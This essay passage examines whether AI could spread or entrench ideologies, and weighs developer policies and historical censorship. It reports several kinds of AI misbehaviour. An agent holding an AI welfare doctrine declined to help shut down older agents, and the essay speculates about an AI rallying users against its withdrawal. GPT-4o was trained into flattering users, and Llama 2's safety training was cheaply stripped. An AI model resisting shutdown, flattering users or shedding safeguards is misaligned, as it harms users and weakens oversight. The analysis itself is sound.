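This is a strong case against the idea that AI will soon convert whole populations, and the weak results of stealth persuasion support it. It is less convincing about personal conversation. Mercier conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would probably persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, but he could not see how anyone would do this on a large scale. Chatbots now do, and in experiments they have changed more minds than elite debaters, although they lost that lead when researchers limited the speed and length of their replies. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects more broadly that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work.

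The argument from demand can also support the opposite conclusion. The fringe of people looking for a doctrine is too small to swing most elections, but sects recruit from it. Some of their demand may also be unmet. False stories are plentiful, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) notes that most people lack easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding, which AI can supply. Miss Lee's converts came for something similar and accepted the doctrine later.

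Rival AI systems can offset each other's influence only if people see answers from more than one. Someone who takes every moral question to the same assistant may never see an opposing view. Asking a second assistant may not help much either, since models from different companies often give similar answers by default.

The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from stable democracies, while many mass movements grew after the old order had lost its authority. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that AI can persuade people but worries more that governments, politicians and the media will erode trust in institutions by using it carelessly. If he is right, AI could help new doctrines by weakening the institutions that compete with them for people's loyalty.

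### How much harm can a doctrine do?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is an essay about the worst cases. It defines ideological fanaticism by three characteristics that reinforce each other:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals;
- a view of the world as a struggle between a sacred in-group and enemies who are evil beyond redemption;
- readiness to do whatever victory seems to require, however violent.

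Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

The essay identifies 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. In the essay's assessment, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The other two are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which the essay attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between states.

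The count includes only intentional killings. One reader objected that this determines the result in advance, because if we leave out accidental famines and epidemics, we should expect people who wanted to kill to be responsible for most of the remaining deaths. The authors replied that intentional killing need not be fanatical, since people also kill for resources, strategic advantage or personal power, as the Congo shows. They added that including famines would not change the result much, because the largest additions would include China's Great Leap Forward, which Mao's ideological zeal helped to cause.

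They focused on intentions because they expected future harm to depend increasingly on what powerful people want, as better technology prevents more deaths from hunger and disease.

The reply answers the charge of circularity, but the choice still matters. According to the essay, colonialism and free-market doctrine probably contributed to famines under British rule. A doctrine can therefore contribute to many deaths without meeting the essay's definition of fanaticism, and a count of intentional killings will miss most of those deaths. The figure of eight in ten also depends on how events are grouped, because the essay splits the Second World War into three entries. The essay's estimate that fanatical actors caused 69% of all deaths from mass violence doesn't depend on grouping, but it relies on the same judgements about who was a fanatic.

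More importantly, the essay shows how often fanaticism lay behind great atrocities, but the argument about AI depends on how often a new doctrine leads to one. Those frequencies can differ enormously. Auguste Comte's Religion of Humanity and the Shakers killed nobody, and neither did most forgotten doctrines. Even if only one new doctrine in 10,000 led to mass killing, fanatical doctrines could still be responsible for most mass killings.

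*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons why AI might raise that share. Rapid change could make people long for certainty, as the turmoil of the Weimar Republic did. A personalised version of an extreme ideology might be the most effective way for a chatbot to win someone over. Events could also move quickly. Fewer than 25 years separated the founding of the Nazi Party from the Holocaust.

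The essay also describes how fanatics put themselves at a disadvantage by quarrelling with potential allies and making practical mistakes because of dogma. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". In the experiments with AI agents, benign doctrines generally spread further than harmful ones. There is no good evidence yet on which of these effects would be stronger.

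A doctrine can also do serious harm without a mass following. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

### Will correction come too late?

The worst outcome would be value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. No ideology has achieved this so far, but some regimes came close to outlasting all their opponents. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI could make such regimes harder to overthrow through mass surveillance, propaganda and censorship. More speculatively, it adds that life extension or digital copies of a ruler's brain could remove the problem of succession.

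The recent AI cases suggest the opposite. Posts about spiralism fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and an AI agent loses its doctrine when someone deletes the file that holds it. Correction was easy because the people who controlled these systems weren't attached to the doctrines. It would be much harder if they believed in them, or if nobody was in control.

### A founder with an AI staff

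The scenario of a human founder using AI requires the fewest new assumptions, because founders have always used the latest medium. AI can take over much of the work of writers, translators and teachers. It can also keep in touch with thousands of followers, which used to require a committee. A founder would still need an organiser like Hong Xiuquan's relative Feng Yunshan, at least until people trust an AI system as Hong's followers trusted Feng.

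The danger grows if AI can also do the work of followers. Dictators have needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, all of whom can desert, stall or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence forces even autocracies to keep some public support. A fanatic who controlled sufficiently powerful AI might not need to persuade many people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that an AI that faithfully did what its owner wanted would make the danger worse, and gives the example of an AI aligned with Stalin.

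In that case Mercier's evidence about persuasion would not be very reassuring, because the harm would depend on who controls the AI rather than on how many people believe the ideology. But this scenario assumes AI that can replace much of a state's workforce and army. A founder with only today's chatbots would still need recruits.

### An owner's values in everyone's assistant

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience and can change what the assistant tells all its users at once. The clearest public example involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X.

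At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt. For a few hours, Grok answered unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa is exterminating its white population. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes it doing this to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

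A chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable evidence, but xAI confirmed the main point. It said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the change got around its review process. xAI did not publicly name the person responsible, so the episode does not show that Musk ordered the change.

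xAI promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team working around the clock and public system prompts, which it then posted online. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. The new measures did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), changes to the chatbot appeared to have encouraged the toxic replies, and xAI removed an instruction afterwards.

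One edited prompt was therefore enough to put a political message into many conversations. There is no evidence that the message persuaded anyone, and it was so out of place that users noticed within hours. But we hear mainly about clumsy attempts. An owner who slanted only the answers to relevant questions might escape notice for much longer. The eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion suggests that brief, occasional hints would have little effect, but it did not test an assistant that spent years slanting its answers whenever users asked about religion or politics.

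### Drift that nobody plans

Values could also become entrenched without anyone trying to promote them. Models learn from what people write, people learn from models, and later models learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loop could fix a population's beliefs in place.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults the AI, which forms its estimate by combining everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

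A trust level of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. Everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth unless

*number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in AI > 1*

Above this threshold, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. New measurements add up steadily, but the recycled confidence multiplies, so early errors soon outweigh anything people observe later. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold when trust is slightly above 0.1 in each direction. Larger groups cross it with less trust, though Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows.

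In this version of the model, people never talk to each other or check facts elsewhere, so it leaves out two common ways of correcting mistakes. It also concerns a question with a correct answer. For values, the closest equivalent to a wrong answer is a moral view that people would have rejected after more thought and argument. In the 1730s, an AI assistant trained on prevailing opinion would probably have told most people who asked that slavery was acceptable. If the slaveholding Quakers had trusted it, Benjamin Lay would have found it even harder to get them to listen.

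Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents running a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. For example, the average opinion on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring started near the middle of the scale, and opinions converged at about 0.9 out of 1. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the same model served as both the agents and the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

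Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test.

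Other results were mixed. Over the full year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks, which would change what they typed without changing their values. The study gives a reason to look for this kind of drift, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have become locked in.

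### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader drift, in which human interests gradually lose their influence over culture (beliefs, values, practices and art). They treat culture as made up of variants that compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, benefit the people who adopt them, while others exploit people's weaknesses. But every variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on, so a doctrine that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community failed. This put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting doctrine could be.

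AI could weaken that limit. If AI systems write, select and pass on more of our culture, cultural variants that suit AI systems may spread even when they are bad for people. AI could also test new variants much faster, which might produce more absolutist moral frameworks and more compelling conspiracy theories. Societies would then have less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness people have learned towards spam.

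Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users and journalists published its strange replies, which ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because models could reproduce it easily.

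*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for leaving out the mechanisms that would produce the predicted outcome. The evidence from AI agents supports that criticism. Doctrines did not survive well on Moltbook without human attention, and agents in the experiments often distorted the ideologies they passed on. The need for human followers was also a weak limit on harmful ideologies in the past, as the death toll of the Taiping Rebellion shows. Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to expect trouble if people become unnecessary to the spread of culture, but their paper does not establish how likely that is.

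### An AI with its own cause

An AI system might also be a value entrepreneur itself, promoting a doctrine because followers would help it achieve a goal of its own. They could campaign for AI rights, oppose the system's shutdown or give it more resources.

The existing evidence is suggestive but ambiguous. Spiralist personas demanded rights for AI, and an agent that had adopted an AI welfare doctrine declined to help shut down older agents. But the personas drew on human science fiction and their users' interests, and researchers had deliberately introduced the welfare doctrine. We don't know whether a model in either case started with a goal and chose a doctrine to serve it, and the fact that a text would benefit AI if people believed it doesn't prove that one did.

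The protests that brought back GPT-4o show why followers could be useful to an AI system, although there is no sign that the model organised them. A more capable system that did try to organise its users could make a company hesitate to withdraw it, which would remove the easiest way to correct the system.

### One dominant doctrine or thousands of small ones

These dangers could have very different outcomes. An owner's influence or unplanned drift could give most people the same values, while making it easier to write new doctrines could produce thousands of small sects.

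| | One dominant doctrine | Many small doctrines |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A moral error affects almost everyone | Isolation, abuse or violence around particular groups |
| Chance that people notice | Low, because few outsiders remain to object | Higher, except when the group meets mainly in private chats |
| What correction requires | A change of mind among those in control, or a powerful rival | Action by families, companies or police, one group at a time |
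| Effect of more varied AI systems | Reduces the danger | May increase it |

A dominant doctrine could be harmful even if it was mild and popular, because it could keep people from correcting their moral mistakes. Few people today would want the moral opinions of 1700 to be permanent, and people in 2300 may feel the same about ours. Doctrines with few followers cause more frequent and visible harm, but they leave other communities intact, and people can compare the results.

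A fringe movement can grow into one that takes over a state, as the Nazi Party did within five years of being on the fringe in 1928. Thousands of small doctrines would mean more candidates for that kind of growth, although they would also compete for the same recruits.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a possibility between the two, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the world that nobody else is willing or able to enter. It gives North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter intervention, as its present-day example, and argues that people under such a regime could suffer terribly even if everyone else lived well.

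The two dangers call for different precautions. If every company trained its assistant to give the same cautious moral answers, fewer users might end up in a sect, but a mistake in those answers would reach nearly everyone. A shared mistake would be less likely if each company or community could shape an assistant around its own values, but a sect could then more easily have an assistant that never questioned its doctrine.

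## What can AI developers do?

Developers decide in training how cautious a model's moral answers are and how much they vary. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document describing the behaviour they aim for, and both companies admit that their models do not always match it.

### When a model reasons its way to a strange conclusion

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation. They describe good values as care for others combined with the practical wisdom to act on it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

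A model that relies on its own moral judgement could argue itself into a dangerous doctrine, or a user could argue it into one. Claude's constitution therefore sets a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, even though Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when it discusses ethics. Claude should respect norms most people share, such as those against murder, lying, torture and exploitation. If an argument leads to a serious conflict with these norms, Claude should take that as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step looks. A few absolute prohibitions apply even if Claude is convinced that ethics requires breaking them.

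Askell and colleagues also put support for human oversight above Claude's broader ethical principles for now. Training is imperfect, so any version of Claude may have mistaken values, and people need to be able to find and correct these before they spread.

The constitution also says Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to reason for themselves instead of relying on it. This matters because a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect society far more than one person with the same opinions. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. If it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong, a test that the chatbot in the eight-week stealth experiment would have failed.

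### OpenAI's rules on steering

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the top rules come only from the company, and nobody can override them. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank next, followed by users' instructions and then weak defaults that the context of a conversation can change.

In February 2025, OpenAI added a chapter called "Seek the truth together" to its Model Spec. It forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes leaving out some viewpoints, concealing relevant facts and refusing to discuss a controversial subject. Objectivity is only a default, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay, and a developer can build a debating partner that defends one position.

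The founder of a movement could still build a chatbot on OpenAI's models that openly argues for a new creed, and the founder's instructions would take priority over users' instructions. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind ChatGPT, but only encourages outside developers to do the same. The founder may not use the model for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or to undermine human autonomy, so what the chatbot may do depends largely on where persuasion becomes manipulation. A sincere missionary who answers doubts all night is probably persuading people, while one who tells lonely users that only the group loves them is manipulating them. Many real cases would fall somewhere between.

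OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document is now organized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the ranking of instructions and the ban on large-scale manipulation essentially unchanged in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

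Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage relevant to AI as a source of values. A model that privately decides what somebody really wants, or "what future society should choose", replaces people's judgement with its own. A model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and give the user a chance to reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

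### Is persuasion a severe risk?

Several companies also have safety frameworks, in which they list dangerous capabilities and what they will do if a model acquires one. They disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, still includes the threshold and lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

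OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it, and OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-4o, as a medium risk for persuasion. The new framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of persuasion's dangers need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

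Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that covering persuasion had been one of the best things about the first framework, and that other companies' equivalents did not cover it. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. He added that the political effects of AI persuasion were still contested.

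OpenAI's criteria suit weapons better than ideologies. The Taiping Rebellion was severe, but the killing began years after Hong Xiuquan read the tract, and no test of the tract's persuasiveness would have predicted it. Value lock-in would be nearly impossible to undo, but nobody knows how to measure how close a society is to it. OpenAI is right that persuasion is hard to fit into such a framework. That is a reason to monitor it in some other way. OpenAI has promised to do so, but has not set a threshold that would require it to delay a release.

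Google's threshold also has gaps. It covers misuse, so it would apply to a founder or government that used a model to convert people, but not clearly to unplanned drift or to a slant the company itself introduced. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that the company mostly judges its own compliance with the framework.

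### Testing for manipulation and slant

To find out whether a model manipulates people, Google DeepMind measures participants' attitudes and then randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One group has no contact with AI, one talks to a model with explicit steering, and one talks to a model with non-explicit steering. The researchers then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They record both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how often the model attempts it), since a model may attempt manipulation constantly without changing anyone's mind, or may succeed with a single attempt.

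Like the experiments on persuasion, these tests rely on recruited participants and planned conversations, so they may miss what happens when someone talks to one persona for weeks.

Tests of political slant are simpler. In November 2025 Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of politically opposed requests. For example, a model might have to argue that Democratic health policy is better and then that Republican health policy is. A Claude model compared the two answers in each pair for depth, quality and willingness to help. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

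OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, with about 500 questions, some neutral and some emotionally charged, on 100 topics. OpenAI used it to check replies for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies showed any sign of bias.

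In both cases a company used its own model to grade its own products, though Anthropic released its test so that others could repeat it. A more basic limit is that comparing the American left with the American right cannot reveal a value both sides share. A model could score 100% and still teach every user that a good life is mainly about personal choice, or promote a doctrine neither side has heard of.

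Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) describes a way to compare the values that AI models express. Researchers examined 300,000 real conversations and reduced the thousands of values Claude expressed to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. They then compared several Claude models, and the same models in different languages. The comparison cannot show which values are right, but a company that runs it before every release might notice that a new version's values have shifted, even if nobody intended it.

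### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had no such warning when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would start testing for flattery and would block a release over behaviour problems alone.

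The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model worse in a way users at first appear to like, and that a company can reverse such a change within days. It is weaker evidence that reversals protect people from new belief systems. Adele Lopez dated the surge in awakened personas to the start of April, more than three weeks before the faulty update, so restoring the previous version could not undo whatever caused the surge. Spiralism continued through the summer.

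Reducing flattery also has a drawback for the company, because users of Claude tended to prefer the conversations that risked misleading them, and GPT-4o's admirers protested when OpenAI retired it.

### Usage policies and published prompts

AI companies' usage policies forbid certain uses of their models, and the companies enforce them by looking for suspicious accounts and closing them. In its first report on covert influence campaigns, in May 2024, OpenAI described five, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None rose above level two on a standard six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, including criminal and propaganda networks.

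In a more sophisticated case, which Anthropic described in April 2025, a commercial operator used Claude to run over 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote the posts and also decided when each account should comment, share or like something. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

These reports are consistent with the evidence that getting attention is harder than producing text. But companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and they are least likely to catch the most careful operators. The rules are also aimed at elections and foreign governments. A ban on political campaigning does not clearly cover a missionary for a new religion, and a company that tried to ban missionaries would have to decide which religions the ban applied to.

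Publishing system prompts helps outsiders check for a different danger, a slant introduced by the AI's owner. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler" two months later, anyone could see that its prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists quickly found the likely cause, but only after Grok's posts had done harm.

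A published prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training, which is where most of its values come from. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Outside developers, including any founder who builds a chatbot to preach, usually keep their prompts private. Still, prompts can do good as well as harm. For example, a short warning in the prompt protected AI agents against self-spreading ideas.

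### Would a conventional model freeze morality?

In 1700, anyone who treated conflict with widely shared norms as a sign of bad reasoning would have concluded that abolitionists reasoned badly. An assistant that follows the conventions of its time could help preserve the mistakes in them.

Anthropic's distinction between thought and action answers part of this. Under Anthropic's rules, an assistant in colonial Philadelphia could have worked through John Woolman's whole argument against slavery with any Quaker who asked. It could even have agreed with him, since his argument conflicted with a custom, not a basic shared norm. Askell and colleagues also write that they do not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the flaws of its time. If Claude comes to see further than people do, they hope it will use legitimate argument to help people see further too. They expect some of their own thinking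 to look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and intend to revise it.

But few slaveholders asked about slavery, so Woolman went to their houses and raised the subject himself. By default, Claude should not volunteer its opinions on contested political questions, and slavery became one as soon as people like Woolman objected to it. Under that default, Claude would have helped a slaveholder with his accounts without mentioning slavery. Shared norms are also less clear than they look, since the slaveholder would have agreed that exploitation is wrong but denied that he was exploiting anyone.

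The best defence of the rule is that a model can influence far more people than Woolman could. Most people who reach a startling moral conclusion are mistaken, and some of the mistakes are monstrous. A person who makes one can usually convince only a few others, but a popular model would repeat it in millions of conversations. The rule also leaves people free to campaign for whatever they like, with a model's help.

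This defence is persuasive as long as people do most of the moral thinking. It weakens as they leave more of that thinking to assistants, because fewer people will then reach conclusions their assistant would not have volunteered. Developers could reduce this problem by having models give the strongest arguments for unpopular views, including views that offend both political sides, whenever someone asks a moral question. Models could do this without campaigning for anything.

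### Is the company a value entrepreneur?

A company that writes a model's values and gives the model to millions of people looks rather like a founder. Lawfare describes Anthropic's approach as political liberalism in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that people with very different world views could all accept. Many traditions, however, put family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy, and Anthropic concedes that its framework is not fully neutral. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, draws attention to the ethicists who shape Claude's values.

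These values can influence what users believe, even if developers intend them only as instructions for the model. In the experiment with morally programmed chatbots, people moved towards the ethical theory of the chatbot they had talked to, although nobody had asked them to adopt it.

Developers can also reply that no neutral model exists. When someone asks whether to take a new job, any useful answer favours some values over others, and a model whose developer gave no thought to the matter would repeat the values in its training texts. If a company is going to influence people's values anyway, it is better to do so through a document they can read and criticise. However, Marx and Luther also published their doctrines, so a company that is open about its values is still a value entrepreneur, though an honest one.

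Developers can also let other people help write the document. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A small model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge model answers, and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the results.

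So the objection is largely correct, at least for companies whose assistants millions of people consult about how to live. That is not a reason to stop writing down values, since the likely alternative is values that nobody outside the company can see. But it does make the choice of values important. A company that teaches its model to strengthen users' own judgement is still promoting a value, and people who think the young should defer to their elders have reason to object. They can still argue with such a model more easily than with one trained to defend a whole doctrine.

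### What open weights change

Most of these measures assume that the model runs on its developer's computers. A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run and alter the model. The developer then loses control over most of what happens next:

| Measure | After somebody downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Values from training | Remain until the user retrains the model |
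| Tests before release | Still informative, but only about the unaltered model |
| System prompt | The user writes it and need not show it to anyone |
| Usage policy | Survives as a licence, but the developer cannot see violations |
| Closing accounts | Impossible, because there are no accounts |
| Rollback or retirement | Affects new downloads only |

Retraining a model is cheap when its weights are public. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal by training an open model on a joke gospel, and he didn't need any company's permission. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, spiralists could have kept their personas running for as long as they liked after February 2026.

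Open weights offer some protection against a single dominant doctrine, because no owner can change the views of every copy overnight. But they are just as available to a sect. A developer has to weigh this before publishing the weights, since it cannot take them back.

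## What can law and public institutions do without deciding which values people may hold?

Many beliefs that are now widely shared once alarmed respectable people. The Quakers expelled the abolitionist Benjamin Lay. In 1644 the English Parliament ordered the burning of a book in which Roger Williams, a minister whom Massachusetts had banished, argued that governments should tolerate every religion, including those he thought false. A ban on values that conflict with accepted opinion would have covered abolition and religious toleration as well as dangerous doctrines. Lawmakers who worry about AI-written ideologies likewise cannot know which of today's fringe doctrines later generations will admire.

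### Mill and Popper on dangerous doctrines

The best-known argument against suppressing opinions comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." Even if the opinion is false, he thought, suppressing it does harm, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them. Mill also rejected the idea that a government can ban a doctrine as harmful without judging whether it is true, because officials can be just as wrong about what is harmful.

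Mill considered the objection that governments act on fallible judgements all the time, for example when they go to war. He replied that we may act on an opinion only because others have been free to refute it. His reply is strong, but it assumes that opponents can hear a doctrine and answer it, as they could with a pamphlet. Nobody else hears what a chatbot tells a user in private. Mill's reasons for leaving doctrines alone are therefore also reasons for making sure that people hear opposing arguments.

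Mill accepted legal limits on some ways of spreading an opinion. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

The philosopher Karl Popper drew a different limit in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), arguing that unlimited tolerance would destroy itself because the intolerant would use it to destroy the tolerant. Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship, although people often quote him as a case for it. The passage quoted in *On the Paradox of Tolerance* supports Mounk, since Popper wrote that suppression would be unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep intolerant philosophies in check. He claimed a right to suppress them only if that failed, for instance because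 their leaders forbade followers to listen to argument and taught them to use "their fists or pistols".

The end of the note, which appears in Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015), is harsher and would have the law treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder. Popper would therefore have banned some speech. But much of his test concerns how a movement treats arguments and opponents, which officials can observe without judging the rest of its doctrine. For example, a chatbot that told followers never to discuss their creed with outsiders would show one of his warning signs.

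### What suppression achieved

Mill believed that persecution can suppress the truth. He wrote that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities had put it down each time.

After Luther, Catholic authorities tried again with lists of forbidden books. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, measured what these lists achieved, using a catalogue of all known books from European presses up to 1650. For cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued each list, they calculated

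*effect = (change in printing of forbidden authors) − (change in printing of other authors)*

Before the University of Paris issued its list of forbidden authors in 1544, an author it named had on average a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. The list reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The estimated effect was larger closer to Paris.

The lists of forbidden authors from Paris and Venice in the 1540s reduced the printing of Protestant authors about as much as that of the others listed. Lists from 1559 onwards had no detectable effect on the printing of Protestant authors, although those of Rome and Parma still seem to have reduced the printing of others. By then, Protestants controlled many territories with their own presses. Censorship seems to have worked best against ideas that could not yet be printed safely elsewhere.

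Censorship also hit books that had nothing to do with heresy. The Roman list of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings, and more than half contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith. In *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), the same economists report that German cities which defied the censors attracted more famous people, who may have helped those cities grow faster. But lively cities may already have been more willing to print forbidden books, so this is weaker evidence than the fall in printing. The study also counts editions, so it doesn't measure what people believed.

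Elections give a more direct measure of support in the case of Germany's Anti-Socialist Law. In 1878, after two attempts on the emperor's life, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck blamed the Social Democrats, although he knew better, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*. The law banned the party's associations, meetings and newspapers. Within a year the authorities had closed more than 200 associations and 400 publications, as Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, reports, and they did not distinguish agitators from social clubs. Courts sentenced about 1,500 people to prison before the law lapsed in September 1890. But socialists could still stand for the national parliament, the Reichstag, as individuals. The results come from German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview*:

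| Election | Social Democratic votes | Share of the vote | Seats | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 493,000 | 9.1% | 12 | No |
| 1878 | 437,000 | 7.6% | 9 | No |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 6.1% | 12 | Yes |
| 1884 | 550,000 | 9.7% | 24 | Yes |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 10.1% | 11 | Yes |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 19.7% | 35 | Yes |
| 1893 | 1,787,000 | 23.3% | 44 | No |

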